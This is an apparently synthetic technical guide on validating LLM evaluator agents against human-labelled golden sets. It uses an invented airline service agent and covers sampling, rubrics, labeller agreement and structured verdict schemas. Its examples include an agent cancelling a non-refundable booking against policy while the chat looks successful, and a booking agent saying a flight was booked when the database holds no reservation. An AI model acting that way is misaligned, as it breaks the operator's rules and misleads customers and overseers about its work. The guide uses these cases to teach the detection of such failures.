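# Checking AI evaluator agents against human-labelled golden sets

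## What an evaluator agent is and why it has to be checked

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do work such as looking up records, changing them and corresponding with people. An evaluator agent, or evaluator, is another language model, with its own prompt and settings, that reads the record of that work and scores it. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge" or a "model-based grader". Companies rely on evaluators to decide whether a new version of an agent is fit for release and to monitor agents that already serve customers. Evaluators can make mistakes, so they have to be checked. The usual way is to run the evaluator on a golden set, a fixed collection of cases that people have already labelled, and see where its scores differ from theirs.

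### Why models score the work of other models

The alternatives to an evaluator agent are code and people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, rates checks written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a right answer can take many forms. In one case, a rigid check on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, rejected the answer 96.12 because it required 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Customer service replies are even harder to check with code, because there are many acceptable ways to tell someone that a ticket is not refundable.

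Human reviewers handle that variety well, but they are slow and expensive. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 episodes (complete runs of an agent on one task), and two people labelled 120 of them. Running all 2,160 episodes and having a language model judge each one twice cost about $88, or four cents per episode. The episodes came from a benchmark that supplies the correct final database state for each task, so a program can check the agent's result against it. A live service has no such answer key, because nobody has worked out in advance how each customer's request should end.

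Agents that operate a computer can also take hundreds of steps to do a task, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, grades those steps as well as the final result. For each step, the evaluator must determine which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent made any progress towards it. A person can do this for a few dozen episodes, but few organisations would pay someone to do it for every episode.

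### What goes in and what comes out

The evaluator receives a task, a trace and a rubric, and returns a verdict. The task is the request together with the conditions for success. The trace is the saved, ordered record of the episode's messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to data. The conversation alone is not enough because, in an example from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. Each entry in the trace has an event identifier, a unique index or ID, so that a claim about the episode can refer to the exact entry that supports it.

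The rubric is the written criteria and scale that both people and the evaluator use. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. It considers a task well made if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

All of this reaches the model through a prompt, and the prompt's wording can affect the grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had eleven models grade English school essays with a rubric and then with a paraphrase of it. The order of the models from harshest to mildest changed considerably, with a Kendall's τ of 0.56, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. The same experiment in Portuguese gave 0.89. Teams therefore store and number each prompt version, which is one exact text of the evaluator's instructions. For the purpose of checking, changing either the prompt version or the model creates a new evaluator.

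### An airline agent with 200 labelled episodes

The example from here on is an invented airline whose service agent may cancel a booking only when company policy allows it. The rules come from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools to serve customers. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the ticket is in economy and the customer has bought travel insurance that covers the case. The agent can cancel only a whole trip that the customer has not yet flown.

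The example is useful because the agent's policy states that the booking tool does not check these conditions. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, a study of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, Cao (2026) describes the agent as the sole enforcer of the rule. In the same benchmark's retail shop, the tools reject many improper requests. In Im's runs without added safeguards, agents changed data in tasks that called for no change in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. The airline policy is also more complicated, as Cao points out, so the missing checks may not explain the whole gap.

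In one episode, modelled on a case of Im's, a customer asks to cancel an economy ticket (event 1). The agent looks up the booking, and the result (event 4) shows a purchase five days old, no insurance, and a flight that is running as planned. Policy requires a refusal, but the agent calls the cancellation tool anyway (event 7), the database changes (event 8), and the customer and agent thank each other. Someone who skims the messages will see a satisfied customer. The failure is at event 7, and a reader can find it only by comparing that event with event 4 and the policy.

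People have labelled 200 of this agent's episodes, passing 160 and failing 40. An episode passes if the agent did what policy required, whether that was to cancel or to refuse, so forbidden cancellations and refusals of permitted ones both fail. The 200 episodes and their labels are the golden set, and the final verdict from human labelling on each episode is its gold label.

### Repeatability and validity

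Repeatability is the extent to which an instrument returns the same result for the same thing, and validity is the extent to which the result reflects what the instrument is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly repeatable, but its readings are wrong. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) gives the example of an examiner who measures candidates' height. The measurements would be very consistent but would reveal nothing about how well the candidates write. Validity still requires repeatability, because scores that vary at random cannot reflect what they are supposed to measure.

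Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not bias. A scale's reading is *x* = *w* + *b* + *e*, where *w* is the true weight, *b* a constant bias and *e* a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of *k* independent readings has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*k*. With a bias of 2 kilos and a σ of half a kilo, the expected squared error is 4.25 for one reading and 4.01 for the average of twenty-five. More readings can reduce only the remaining 0.01, because the other 4 comes from the bias. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated calls to essay-grading models made their scores more stable but no more accurate. In scoring, the counterpart of *b* is severity, a systematic tendency to score lower or higher than the human reference.

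The same distinction applies to pass and fail verdicts. A program that returned "pass" for every airline episode without reading it would be perfectly repeatable. It would even agree with 160 of the 200 gold labels, but it would miss all 40 failures. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give a similar limiting case in *Reliability without Validity* for evaluators that compare two answers. An evaluator that always prefers whichever answer comes first would earn a perfect score for consistency. They call self-agreement necessary but insufficient for a good evaluator. Actual evaluators can come close to these extremes. Im's evaluator repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes but passed most of the failed ones.

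The owner of the scale can fix the problem by weighing a known weight and subtracting the error from later readings. A golden set serves the same purpose as the known weight. One weight is enough for a scale with a constant offset, but an evaluator's accuracy may vary with what it is judging. It may judge insurance claims well but the 24-hour rule very badly, so the airline needs many labelled episodes of different kinds.

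### What calibration means here

The word "calibration" is used in two ways. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and researchers apply the same standard to the probabilities that language models state. Calibrating an evaluator means comparing it with gold labels and then adjusting its prompt, or the scores reported from it, accordingly. An evaluator that returns only pass or fail, with no probability, can still be well or badly calibrated in this second sense.

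*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the basic loop. The team runs the evaluator on items that experts have scored, measures how often the scores match exactly and how far apart they are on average, studies the mismatches, changes the prompt, and repeats. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) add the restriction that once the human labelling rules are final, the team may change the evaluator to fit the labels but may not redefine the labels. Otherwise, a team could reach perfect agreement by persuading its experts to change their labels. Goldfarb and colleagues stop when agreement no longer improves, or when the evaluator agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

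They also report that, in their tests on AI news answers, evaluators calibrated to experts beat uncalibrated frontier models on every measure of source quality. However, they work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, and they tested only news, so the size of the benefit in other domains is uncertain.

### Essay raters and crowd workers

Examination bodies had this problem with human graders long before language models existed. At ETS, the American testing organisation where McClellan directed human scoring, raters first study the rubric and pre-scored sample essays, then take a calibration test on essays that experts have already scored. Those who fail are retrained and can try once more, but a second failure bars them from scoring during that shift. Raters who qualify then receive further pre-scored essays, called validity responses, unmarked among their ordinary work. At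 least two experts have independently verified the score of each validity response. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) describes a testing programme with an experienced, stable pool of raters where about one in 20 responses was a validity response, and another that used human raters only occasionally, where the rate was one in ten.

ETS also has pairs of raters score the same essay, but McClellan cautions that two raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way. Raters also rescore essays from an earlier sitting of the exam to catch changes in scoring over time.

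The practice continued after scoring software was introduced. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System*, proposed ways to monitor both the program and the human raters. McCaffrey and colleagues call for continual checks of scoring engines, with human ratings as one of the benchmarks. In one of their case studies, an upgraded engine replaced an old one. The two engines' scores correlated at 0.992, but the case for switching rested on how well each engine predicted human scores. Compared with guessing the average human score every time, the upgraded engine reduced squared error by 76% and the old engine by 66%. One advantage of such engines over an evaluator built on a language model is that they give the same essay the same score every time until somebody changes the scoring model.

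A rougher version of the method comes from crowdsourcing, in which a company divides a large job among many online workers. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes how companies hide questions whose answers they already know among the tasks and calculate from the replies how far to trust each worker. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that this fails if workers pool their knowledge and learn to recognise the planted questions. The practice has since spread to the labelling of data for AI. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens of such questions, up to about a hundred, that have certain answers and resemble the rest of the work in format and distribution.

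Those two properties conflict wherever the ordinary work contains doubtful cases. ETS picks clear examples for its validity responses, which, as McClellan concedes, leaves out the borderline essays. That is tolerable when the main worry is a tired or careless rater. Carelessness is seldom the worry with an evaluator agent, and a golden set of only easy cases would leave out the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

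### The chain of checks

For the airline, the whole procedure runs in this order:

1. People label the 200 episodes by the rubric and settle on one gold label for each.
2. The evaluator scores the same episodes without seeing the labels, with its randomness turned down as far as it will go. It returns a structured score, meaning fixed fields with permitted values, which include the identifiers of the events behind the verdict.
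3. A program looks up those events in the trace. If the evaluator has failed an episode for a forbidden cancellation at event 7, then event 7 had better be a cancellation.
4. The team compares the verdicts with the gold labels, keeping the 160 passes and the 40 failures apart.
5. Whenever someone rewrites the prompt, the new version scores the golden set as well. The team admits it only if any deterioration stays within a tolerance, a limit fixed beforehand.
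6. From then on the team watches for drift, a change in the scoring that nobody made on purpose. A provider may have altered the underlying model, for instance, while the prompt stayed exactly as it was.

An error in the first step spreads to the rest, because every later comparison takes the gold labels as correct.

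## Building the golden set from human judgements

### Choosing the episodes

The airline could label a random sample of last month's episodes. The share of failures in the sample directly estimates the share in all the traffic, but 200 episodes may contain very few failures. If 7% of episodes fail, the team can expect about 14 failures in the sample. If an evaluator missed three of those 14, the 95% confidence interval for its overall miss rate would run from 5% to 51%.

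So the team labels more failures than a random sample would contain, which requires a quick way to find likely failures. Suppose the agent handled 10,000 episodes in the month, and a short program flags the 1,000 in which it cancelled an economy ticket more than 24 hours after purchase. Some of those cancellations were proper, because the customer had insurance or the airline had cancelled the flight. People label a random sample of 100 flagged episodes and another of 100 from the remaining 9,000. They find 36 failures in the first sample and 4 in the second, which gives the golden set its 40 failures and 160 passes.

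A fifth of the episodes in the golden set are failures, but the estimated failure rate for the month's traffic is only 7.2% because the golden set includes a larger share of the flagged episodes. Each labelled episode from the flagged group represents 10 episodes in the traffic, and each of the others represents 90. The golden set has 36 failures from the flagged group and 4 from the others, so the estimated total is 36 × 10 + 4 × 90 = 720. To calculate this, the team needs a record of which group each episode came from and how large the group was. The estimate is rough because half of the 720 failures are extrapolated from four labelled episodes.

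Borderline cases should have their own group and weight. For the airline, these might be requests that arrive close to the 24-hour limit, or insurance claims with an unusual reason. The set should also resemble the runs the evaluator will later judge. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of computer-using agents, takes its episodes from many agents because they differ in how they act and how they fail. It also excludes runs in which a website blocked the agent or the network went down, so that a "fail" always means that the agent failed.

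### Sampling by the evaluator's own verdicts

If an evaluator is already running, its verdicts offer another way to find likely failures. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, did this for a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, where a language model marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They audited 450 marked answers, balanced across six subject areas and five agents, and aimed for 225 that the evaluator had called correct and 225 that it had called incorrect. One person judged each answer without seeing the evaluator's verdict. The published counts come to 229 and 221:

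| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Evaluator: incorrect | 9 | 212 | 221 |

The rows can be read directly. When the evaluator called an answer correct, people agreed 90.4% of the time, and when it called one incorrect, they agreed 95.9% of the time. The column proportions depend on how many answers of each verdict the auditors chose to include, so dividing 212 by 234 does not establish that the evaluator catches 91% of wrong answers.

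An evaluator with the same row percentages might pass 900 of every 1,000 answers in ordinary use. About 86 of the 900 answers it passed would be wrong, as would about 96 of the 100 it failed, so it would catch 96 of 182 wrong answers, or 53%. If it passed only 400 of every 1,000, it would catch 94%. The agents in LongDS-Bench scored about 41% on average, so the raw figure is close to the reweighted one there, but it would be badly misleading for an airline whose agent is usually right. The overall agreement of 93.1% needs the same reweighting, although it changes less.

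### Choosing a typical sample with Metric Match

Some teams can afford only a few dozen expert labels and want the labelled items to be as typical of the whole pool as possible. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose the items. These models can cheaply score the entire pool, which gives *A*, the evaluator's average agreement with them over all items. The program then draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford, calculates the same average *A*<sub>S</sub> within each subset *S*, and selects the subset with the smallest |*A*<sub>S</sub> − *A*| for people to label. The method assumes that a subset typical of the evaluator's agreement with other models will also be typical of its agreement with people.

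On 15 sets of human scores, with 5 to 50 labels, the method reduced the average error of the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. However, it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and a team usually gets one trial. By 50 labels, that share was close to half. Unell and colleagues also designed the method for graded scores and correlation-type measures, and a typical sample of airline episodes would still contain few failures. With 200 pass-or-fail labels, the airline gains more from sampling the flagged group heavily.

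### Writing a rubric that people can apply

A large judgement is easier to make consistently when the rubric divides it into small ones. The most thorough example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. The rubric for each paper is a tree that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements, down to leaves that are each marked pass or fail. The team kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took weeks to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's authors, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

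Starace and colleagues built a golden set called JudgeEval to check their evaluator. It consists of partial replications of five papers, which human experts marked pass or fail on each leaf of the grading rubric. The evaluator they adopted, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 on JudgeEval, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of an evaluator's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds.

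Labelling each leaf separately produces many labels from each expensive attempt, but they carry less information than their number suggests. For example, an attempt that lacks the script for reproducing its results fails every leaf about execution or results. Hundreds of labels from five papers also provide evidence about only those five papers.

The airline's rubric can be much shorter. Labellers decide whether the trip qualified for cancellation under the policy and whether the agent cancelled it, and the episode passes if the two answers match. They will still find gaps. If a customer writes in 23 hours and 50 minutes after booking and the agent cancels 20 minutes later, the rubric has to specify which time counts. Without that rule, two careful people may give opposite labels for equally good reasons. Labelling often changes the criteria themselves, which is part of the question of who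 calibrates the evaluator.

### Labelling blind and measuring agreement

At least two people should label each episode, without seeing each other's verdicts or the evaluator's. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for hiding the evaluator's verdict. In a separate part of their work, OpenAI's coding agent Codex sorted agents' mistakes into categories. People who categorised 200 mistakes without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, people saw the label and the evidence for it, and agreement was 89.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differ, but the second sample deliberately included cases that are hard to tell apart, which should have lowered agreement. The most likely explanation is that seeing the labels swayed people. If an evaluator's verdicts sway the people labelling the golden set in the same way, its measured agreement with that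 set will be too high.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the golden sets here. It contains 1,302 episodes of agents, built on four language models, doing website tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts in web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and could open the website's underlying structure when the screenshots were not enough. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each episode, giving 3,906 labels in total: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions without making progress.

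A second person labelled only one agent's episodes on one of the benchmarks, at most 100 of the 1,302. The two labellers agreed on success in 89.3% of them. Limiting the second labelling was a sensible way to save work, but it leaves the agreement on the other agents and websites unknown. The airline has only 200 episodes, so it can have two people label all of them.

Suppose two people label 200 episodes for a golden set. They both pass 152, both fail 32, and disagree on 16, with each failing 8 of those. They agree on 92% of the episodes, but two people who each failed a fifth of the episodes at random would agree on about 68%. Cohen's kappa, whose formula is given with the other error measures, corrects for this chance agreement. A simpler check is to look only at the 48 episodes that at least one person failed. Both people failed 32 of these, or two thirds, so they agree much less about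 what counts as a failure than their overall agreement suggests.

### Settling the disagreements

Someone must now decide the 16 split episodes. In *OSReward*, a unanimous verdict is final, and two senior reviewers study the remaining episodes together and settle them by discussion. Lù and colleagues had the labellers discuss their disagreements themselves. Voting is quicker, and Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* to set reference marks for 1,151 answers to physics questions. They took the majority mark from three human markers. All three agreed on 76.7% of answers, and two agreed on a further 20.5%. On the remaining 2.8%, all three gave different marks, so the researchers used the rounded average.

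Discussion works better than voting for agent episodes because many disagreements come from oversights. One labeller may have missed the entry at event 4 that shows no insurance, and will change their verdict once they see it. In a vote, two people who missed the entry could outvote the one who read it. The reviewers should record the reason for each decision and the identifiers of the events that support it. If they pass 8 of the airline's 16 split episodes and fail the other 8, the totals come to 160 passes and 40 fails.

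*OSReward* also drops episodes with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label on them. That makes sense for damaged recordings, but not for episodes that people found difficult, because the golden set needs hard cases.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

An evaluator cannot be expected to agree with human labels more closely than human experts agree with each other. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this limit before choosing an evaluator for *ELBench*, a benchmark of language models for education. Three experts independently scored 300 responses, 100 from each of three kinds of teaching task. After a consensus review of the disagreements, the median of their scores became the gold label. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.856 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scores that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

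Five candidate models then scored the same responses. The best, Qwen3.6, reached 0.83 against the gold labels, and the others ranged from 0.75 to 0.80. All five did worst on the task where the experts agreed least. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the chosen evaluator's scores track expert scores about as closely as experts' scores track each other.

The comparison slightly favours the evaluator, because 0.856 is the agreement between two individuals, while the evaluator was compared with the median of three. A median contains less random error than one person's score, so it is easier to match. If each expert's score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error, and pairs of experts agree at 0.856, an evaluator that always returned the true score would agree with a single expert at about 0.92 and with the median of three at about 0.96. Human agreement is therefore a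 useful reference point, but a good evaluator could exceed it. A fairer test would compare both the evaluator and each expert with the median of the other experts.

If the labellers barely agree, such comparisons are worth little, because an evaluator's disagreement with the gold labels might come from its own mistakes or the labellers'. Xu and colleagues' audit of 450 answers has a milder form of this problem. Only one person judged each answer, so the audit doesn't measure how many of the 31 disagreements were human errors.

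### Wrong labels

Some gold labels will be wrong even after review, and when failures are scarce, a few errors can greatly distort measured fail recall. Suppose a golden set has 160 labelled passes and 40 labelled failures, but 4 of those failures are really passes. A perfect evaluator would pass those four, so its measured fail recall would be 36 out of 40, or 90% instead of 100%, even though only 2% of all the labels are wrong. Four errors among the labelled passes would lower its measured pass recall by only 2.5 percentage points.

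Labels that come from a program need checking too. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' official rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the episodes that their experts judged successful. As with CORE-Bench, some rules rejected right answers because of their form, so an evaluator that correctly accepted those answers would have been marked wrong.

To find wrong labels, reviewers should check episodes on which the evaluator and the golden set disagree, mixed at random with some on which they agree, without being told which are which. If the team reviews only the disagreements, every correction will raise the evaluator's score, and errors that the evaluator shares with the labellers will go unnoticed.

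### Episodes on which competent people differ

Other labels are open to dispute without being wrong. For example, an airline customer whose insurance covers illness might say she is too anxious to fly. One labeller may decide that the insurance applies, another that it does not, and a third may find both readings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this last case, in which the criteria allow one person to accept more than one verdict. They argue that making labellers choose a single verdict discards information a team needs to compare evaluators.

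Two invented episodes illustrate the loss. Each row gives the share of a large group of labellers who would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either:

| Verdicts a labeller would accept | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Only pass | 60% | 20% |
| Only fail | 40% | 0% |
| Either | 0% | 80% |

If labellers who accept either verdict toss a coin, both episodes receive 60% passes and 40% fails, and a majority vote records a pass for each. Yet 40% of labellers think the agent broke the policy in episode A, whereas everyone would accept a pass in episode B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced single verdicts cannot, in general, distinguish such cases unless the task is fully specified, meaning that its instructions tell labellers what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable, such as choosing "maybe".

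Forcing raters to choose one verdict can lead a team to pick the wrong evaluator, because models and people may differ in how they resolve open cases, where more than one verdict is reasonable. An evaluator might find the same verdicts reasonable as people do, but fail the open cases that people pass. It would then look worse than one that misjudges clear cases but happens to resolve open ones as people do. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that an evaluator selected using the usual forced labels could perform up to 31% worse than the one selected by their method. They simulated people's full sets of acceptable verdicts instead of collecting them, using a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other, so the loss in a real project could be much smaller.

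They first recommend specifying the task fully wherever possible, as the airline can with its 24-hour rule. Where that is impossible, labellers should mark every verdict they find reasonable. If a team already has forced labels, it can collect both types of label for a small subset and use the relation between them to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 items labelled both ways worked almost as well as complete data.

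One practical objection to keeping the whole spread of opinion is that the airline must eventually decide whether its agent may cancel the anxious customer's ticket, and the agent can't act on a policy of "60% yes". Two labellers also give only a rough picture of the spread. A reasonable compromise is to settle on one gold label for every episode, keep each person's original verdict beside it, and ask a few more people to judge the contestable episodes. The team can then report the evaluator's results with and without those episodes. If the evaluator loses points mainly on them, the team should probably revise the policy before the prompt.

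### Freezing and splitting the set

After settling the labels, the team freezes the set and gives it a version number. The version should include the traces, the rubric, the airline policy in force at the time, every labeller's original verdict, the reviewers' reasons and the sampling weights. Corrections go into a new version, and the team then rescores any evaluators it wants to compare. If someone instead fixed the four wrong labels above without recording the change, fail recall would rise from 90% to 100%, and the team might attribute the improvement to the latest prompt.

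The team then divides the episodes by use:

| Part | Passes | Failures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 5 | 5 | Shown to the evaluator with their labels |
| Development | 75 | 15 | Read and reread while improving the prompt |
| Held-out test | 80 | 20 | Scored only when a prompt is finished |

An episode that appears in the prompt with its label cannot test the evaluator, because the prompt contains the answer. Development episodes become less useful as a test more gradually. Each time someone rewrites the prompt to fix a mismatch, the prompt fits those episodes a little better, and the score on them rises faster than the evaluator's real accuracy. Choosing among candidate evaluators has the same effect on a smaller scale. Jiang and colleagues picked the best of five evaluators on their 300 responses and reported its agreement on the same 300, which tends to overstate the winner's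 agreement. The effect is probably small in their case, since Qwen3.6 led on all three kinds of task.

Related episodes should stay in the same part. Lù and colleagues divided their set by task, with 51 tasks (196 episodes) for development and 300 tasks (1,106 episodes) for testing, so that different agents' attempts at the same task stayed together. The airline should likewise keep all episodes about one booking in the same part.

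Splitting a small set leaves few failures to test on. If the test part has 20 failures, changing the verdict on one of them moves fail recall by five percentage points. The airline can, however, use all 200 episodes once to measure a first prompt, provided the prompt contains no examples and its author wrote it without studying the labels.

### What the evaluator may see

Labelled examples in the prompt do not always help. Yeadon and colleagues had five language models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Adding sample essays with their marks to the prompt moved the models' average mark close to the human average, but the models' ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking. A team that checks only whether its evaluator fails about as many episodes as people do could therefore miss that it is failing the wrong ones.

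Many evaluators also receive a reference answer, which is easy to confuse with a gold label. A reference answer describes a correct response to the task, and the evaluator reads it before judging. A gold label is the human judgement of one particular response, and the evaluator must not see that label. For the customer with the uninsured economy ticket, the reference answer is "refuse, and leave the booking unchanged". The gold label for the episode in which the agent cancelled anyway is "fail".

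Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of giving models wrong reference answers. On the structured physics questions, official solutions brought the models' marks closer to the human marks. False solutions made the models' marks less accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that the models defer to whatever reference they receive. The answers kept their ranking, so a measure based on ranking alone would not have detected the loss of accuracy.

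A wrong reference answer therefore makes the evaluator's verdicts less accurate, while a wrong gold label affects only the measurement of that accuracy. A good golden set can expose wrong reference answers if its labellers worked from the policy and the trace. If they relied on the same reference answers as the evaluator, they may make the same mistakes and so agree with it. The LongDS-Bench auditors saw the reference answers, so their 93.1% agreement with the evaluator is not evidence that those answers were right.

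## Forcing the evaluator to return a structured score

If an evaluator writes a paragraph about each episode, someone still has to work out whether the paragraph means pass or fail. Comparing the evaluator with the gold labels requires one clear verdict per episode, and checking its evidence requires event identifiers that a program can look up. Teams therefore have the evaluator fill in a form, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A schema specifies the form's fields and the values each may take.

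### A schema for the airline

The airline's cancellation rule gives two criteria. The agent should cancel only trips that the policy allows it to cancel, and it should refuse only requests that the policy requires it to refuse. The evaluator returns one record for each criterion. For the customer with the uninsured economy ticket, the first record might be:

```json
{
  "criterion": "cancelled_only_if_allowed",
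  "applies": true,
  "events": [4, 7],
  "reason": "Event 4 shows an economy ticket bought five days earlier, no insurance and a flight running as planned. The agent cancelled it at event 7.",
  "verdict": "fail"
}
```

| Field | Permitted values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| criterion | One of the two criterion names | Links the verdict to a line of the rubric |
| applies | true or false | Separates "nothing to judge" from "pass" |
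| events | A list of whole numbers | Points to the evidence in the trace |
| reason | A sentence or two | Lets people see why a verdict differs from the gold label |
| verdict | pass, fail, unclear, or null if the criterion does not apply | Gives a program something to count |

A program then works out the episode's result. The episode fails if any applicable criterion fails, and passes if at least one criterion applies and all applicable ones pass. Other episodes with an "unclear" verdict go to a person.

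The "applies" field lets the evaluator record that a criterion is not relevant to a conversation. OpenAI's documentation page *Structured Outputs* warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. If a customer only asks about baggage, an evaluator without this field would have to pass or fail a cancellation that never happened.

The same field can also hide failures. If the evaluator marks the first criterion as inapplicable when the agent did cancel a trip, the forbidden cancellation is not counted. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make a model supply information that their own code already has. The trace shows whether the agent called the cancellation tool, so a program can set "applies" for this criterion. The evaluator should decide only where interpretation is necessary, such as whether a customer who writes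 "I may not make it on Friday" is asking to cancel. The program should also reject contradictory records, such as one in which "applies" is false and the verdict is "fail".

Restricting the verdict to fixed values prevents the evaluator from returning scores outside the permitted scale. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of evaluators for an AI dental hygiene coach, found such scores, and its researchers had to map them back onto the scale.

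### Why the reason comes before the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Let *x* be the trace and rubric, *r* the reason and *v* the verdict. An evaluator that writes the reason first draws its verdict from P(*v* | *x*, *r*), while one that writes the verdict first draws it from P(*v* | *x*) and can then only justify the verdict it has already given. In the airline example, writing "no insurance" before the verdict should make a "fail" more likely, but writing it afterwards cannot change the verdict.

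An evaluator can return fields in a different order from the schema without anyone noticing. OpenAI's models follow the schema's order, but according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude models return all required fields before the optional ones. If a team lists the reason before the verdict but marks only the verdict as required, Claude will return the verdict first. Marking every field as required avoids this.

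The order probably matters less for models that reason before they answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 always does, because the model may decide on a verdict during that reasoning. The written reason still helps people study mismatches, although it may not describe how the model reached its verdict. The reason should be short, since Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can cause the model to refuse the request.

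### Asking for the format and parsing the reply

The simplest way to get a structured score is to describe the format in the prompt and have a program extract the fields from the reply. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested how well 37 models followed such instructions on 15 harmless items, using four formats: a verdict at the end of the reply, a verdict in double brackets, JSON somewhere in the reply, and JSON alone. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced verdicts in double brackets and replies that included JSON, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone.

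The researchers kept the 30 models that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes omitted closing brackets, so they made their parser more tolerant instead of excluding the model. That model is now several generations old, and a tolerant parser can work well with newer ones. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of evaluators that score investment banking slide decks, recovered 1,661 of 1,666 requested scores.

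A parser can also extract the wrong value without reporting an error. One that searches for "fail" would misread "the agent did not fail to check the ticket". Teams that parse free text should compare the extracted values with the raw replies, as the researchers did in the slide-deck study.

### Forcing a tool call

The second method uses the interface through which agents call tools. A developer describes each tool with a schema for its inputs, and the model calls the tool by writing inputs that match the schema. To get a structured score, the team defines a tool with a name such as "record_verdict", whose inputs are the fields of the form, and sets the interface so that the model must call it. The tool doesn't need to do anything. In 2024, the software developer Simon Willison described using the same trick to extract data, with a function he never intended to run.

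An evaluator that is required to call a tool can still give it invalid inputs. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers and may receive the word "two" instead of the number 2. Anthropic's "strict" setting prevents this with constrained decoding, the third method.

Claude Opus 5.5 no longer accepts requests that force a tool call, whether to a particular tool or to any available tool, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The same change applies to Claude Fable 5.1. An evaluator that forces tool calls on Claude Opus 5 will therefore return errors when the team switches to Opus 5.5.

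Anthropic offers two replacements. A team can let the model decide whether to call the tool, with strict inputs and a prompt that explains when to call it, or it can apply the schema directly to the model's reply. The second option suits an evaluator better because, under the first, the model may answer in ordinary text and never call the tool.

OpenAI still documents both ways of forcing a call. However, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accept tools only through its Responses interface, so older code that uses Chat Completions must change. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* confirms that the new models also support structured replies without tools, so a team that wants one evaluator design for both companies' models can avoid tools.

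### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. It works as follows:

1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which text may come next at any point in the record.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid record and sets the probability of all others to zero.
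4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It selects a token from the result, adds it to the record, and returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *A*</sub> *p*(*u*).

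Suppose the airline's evaluator has reached the verdict field of a criterion that applies, and each permitted verdict is a single token:

| Next token | Original probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| pass | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| unclear | 0.10 | Yes | 0.125 |
| partial | 0.15 | No | 0 |
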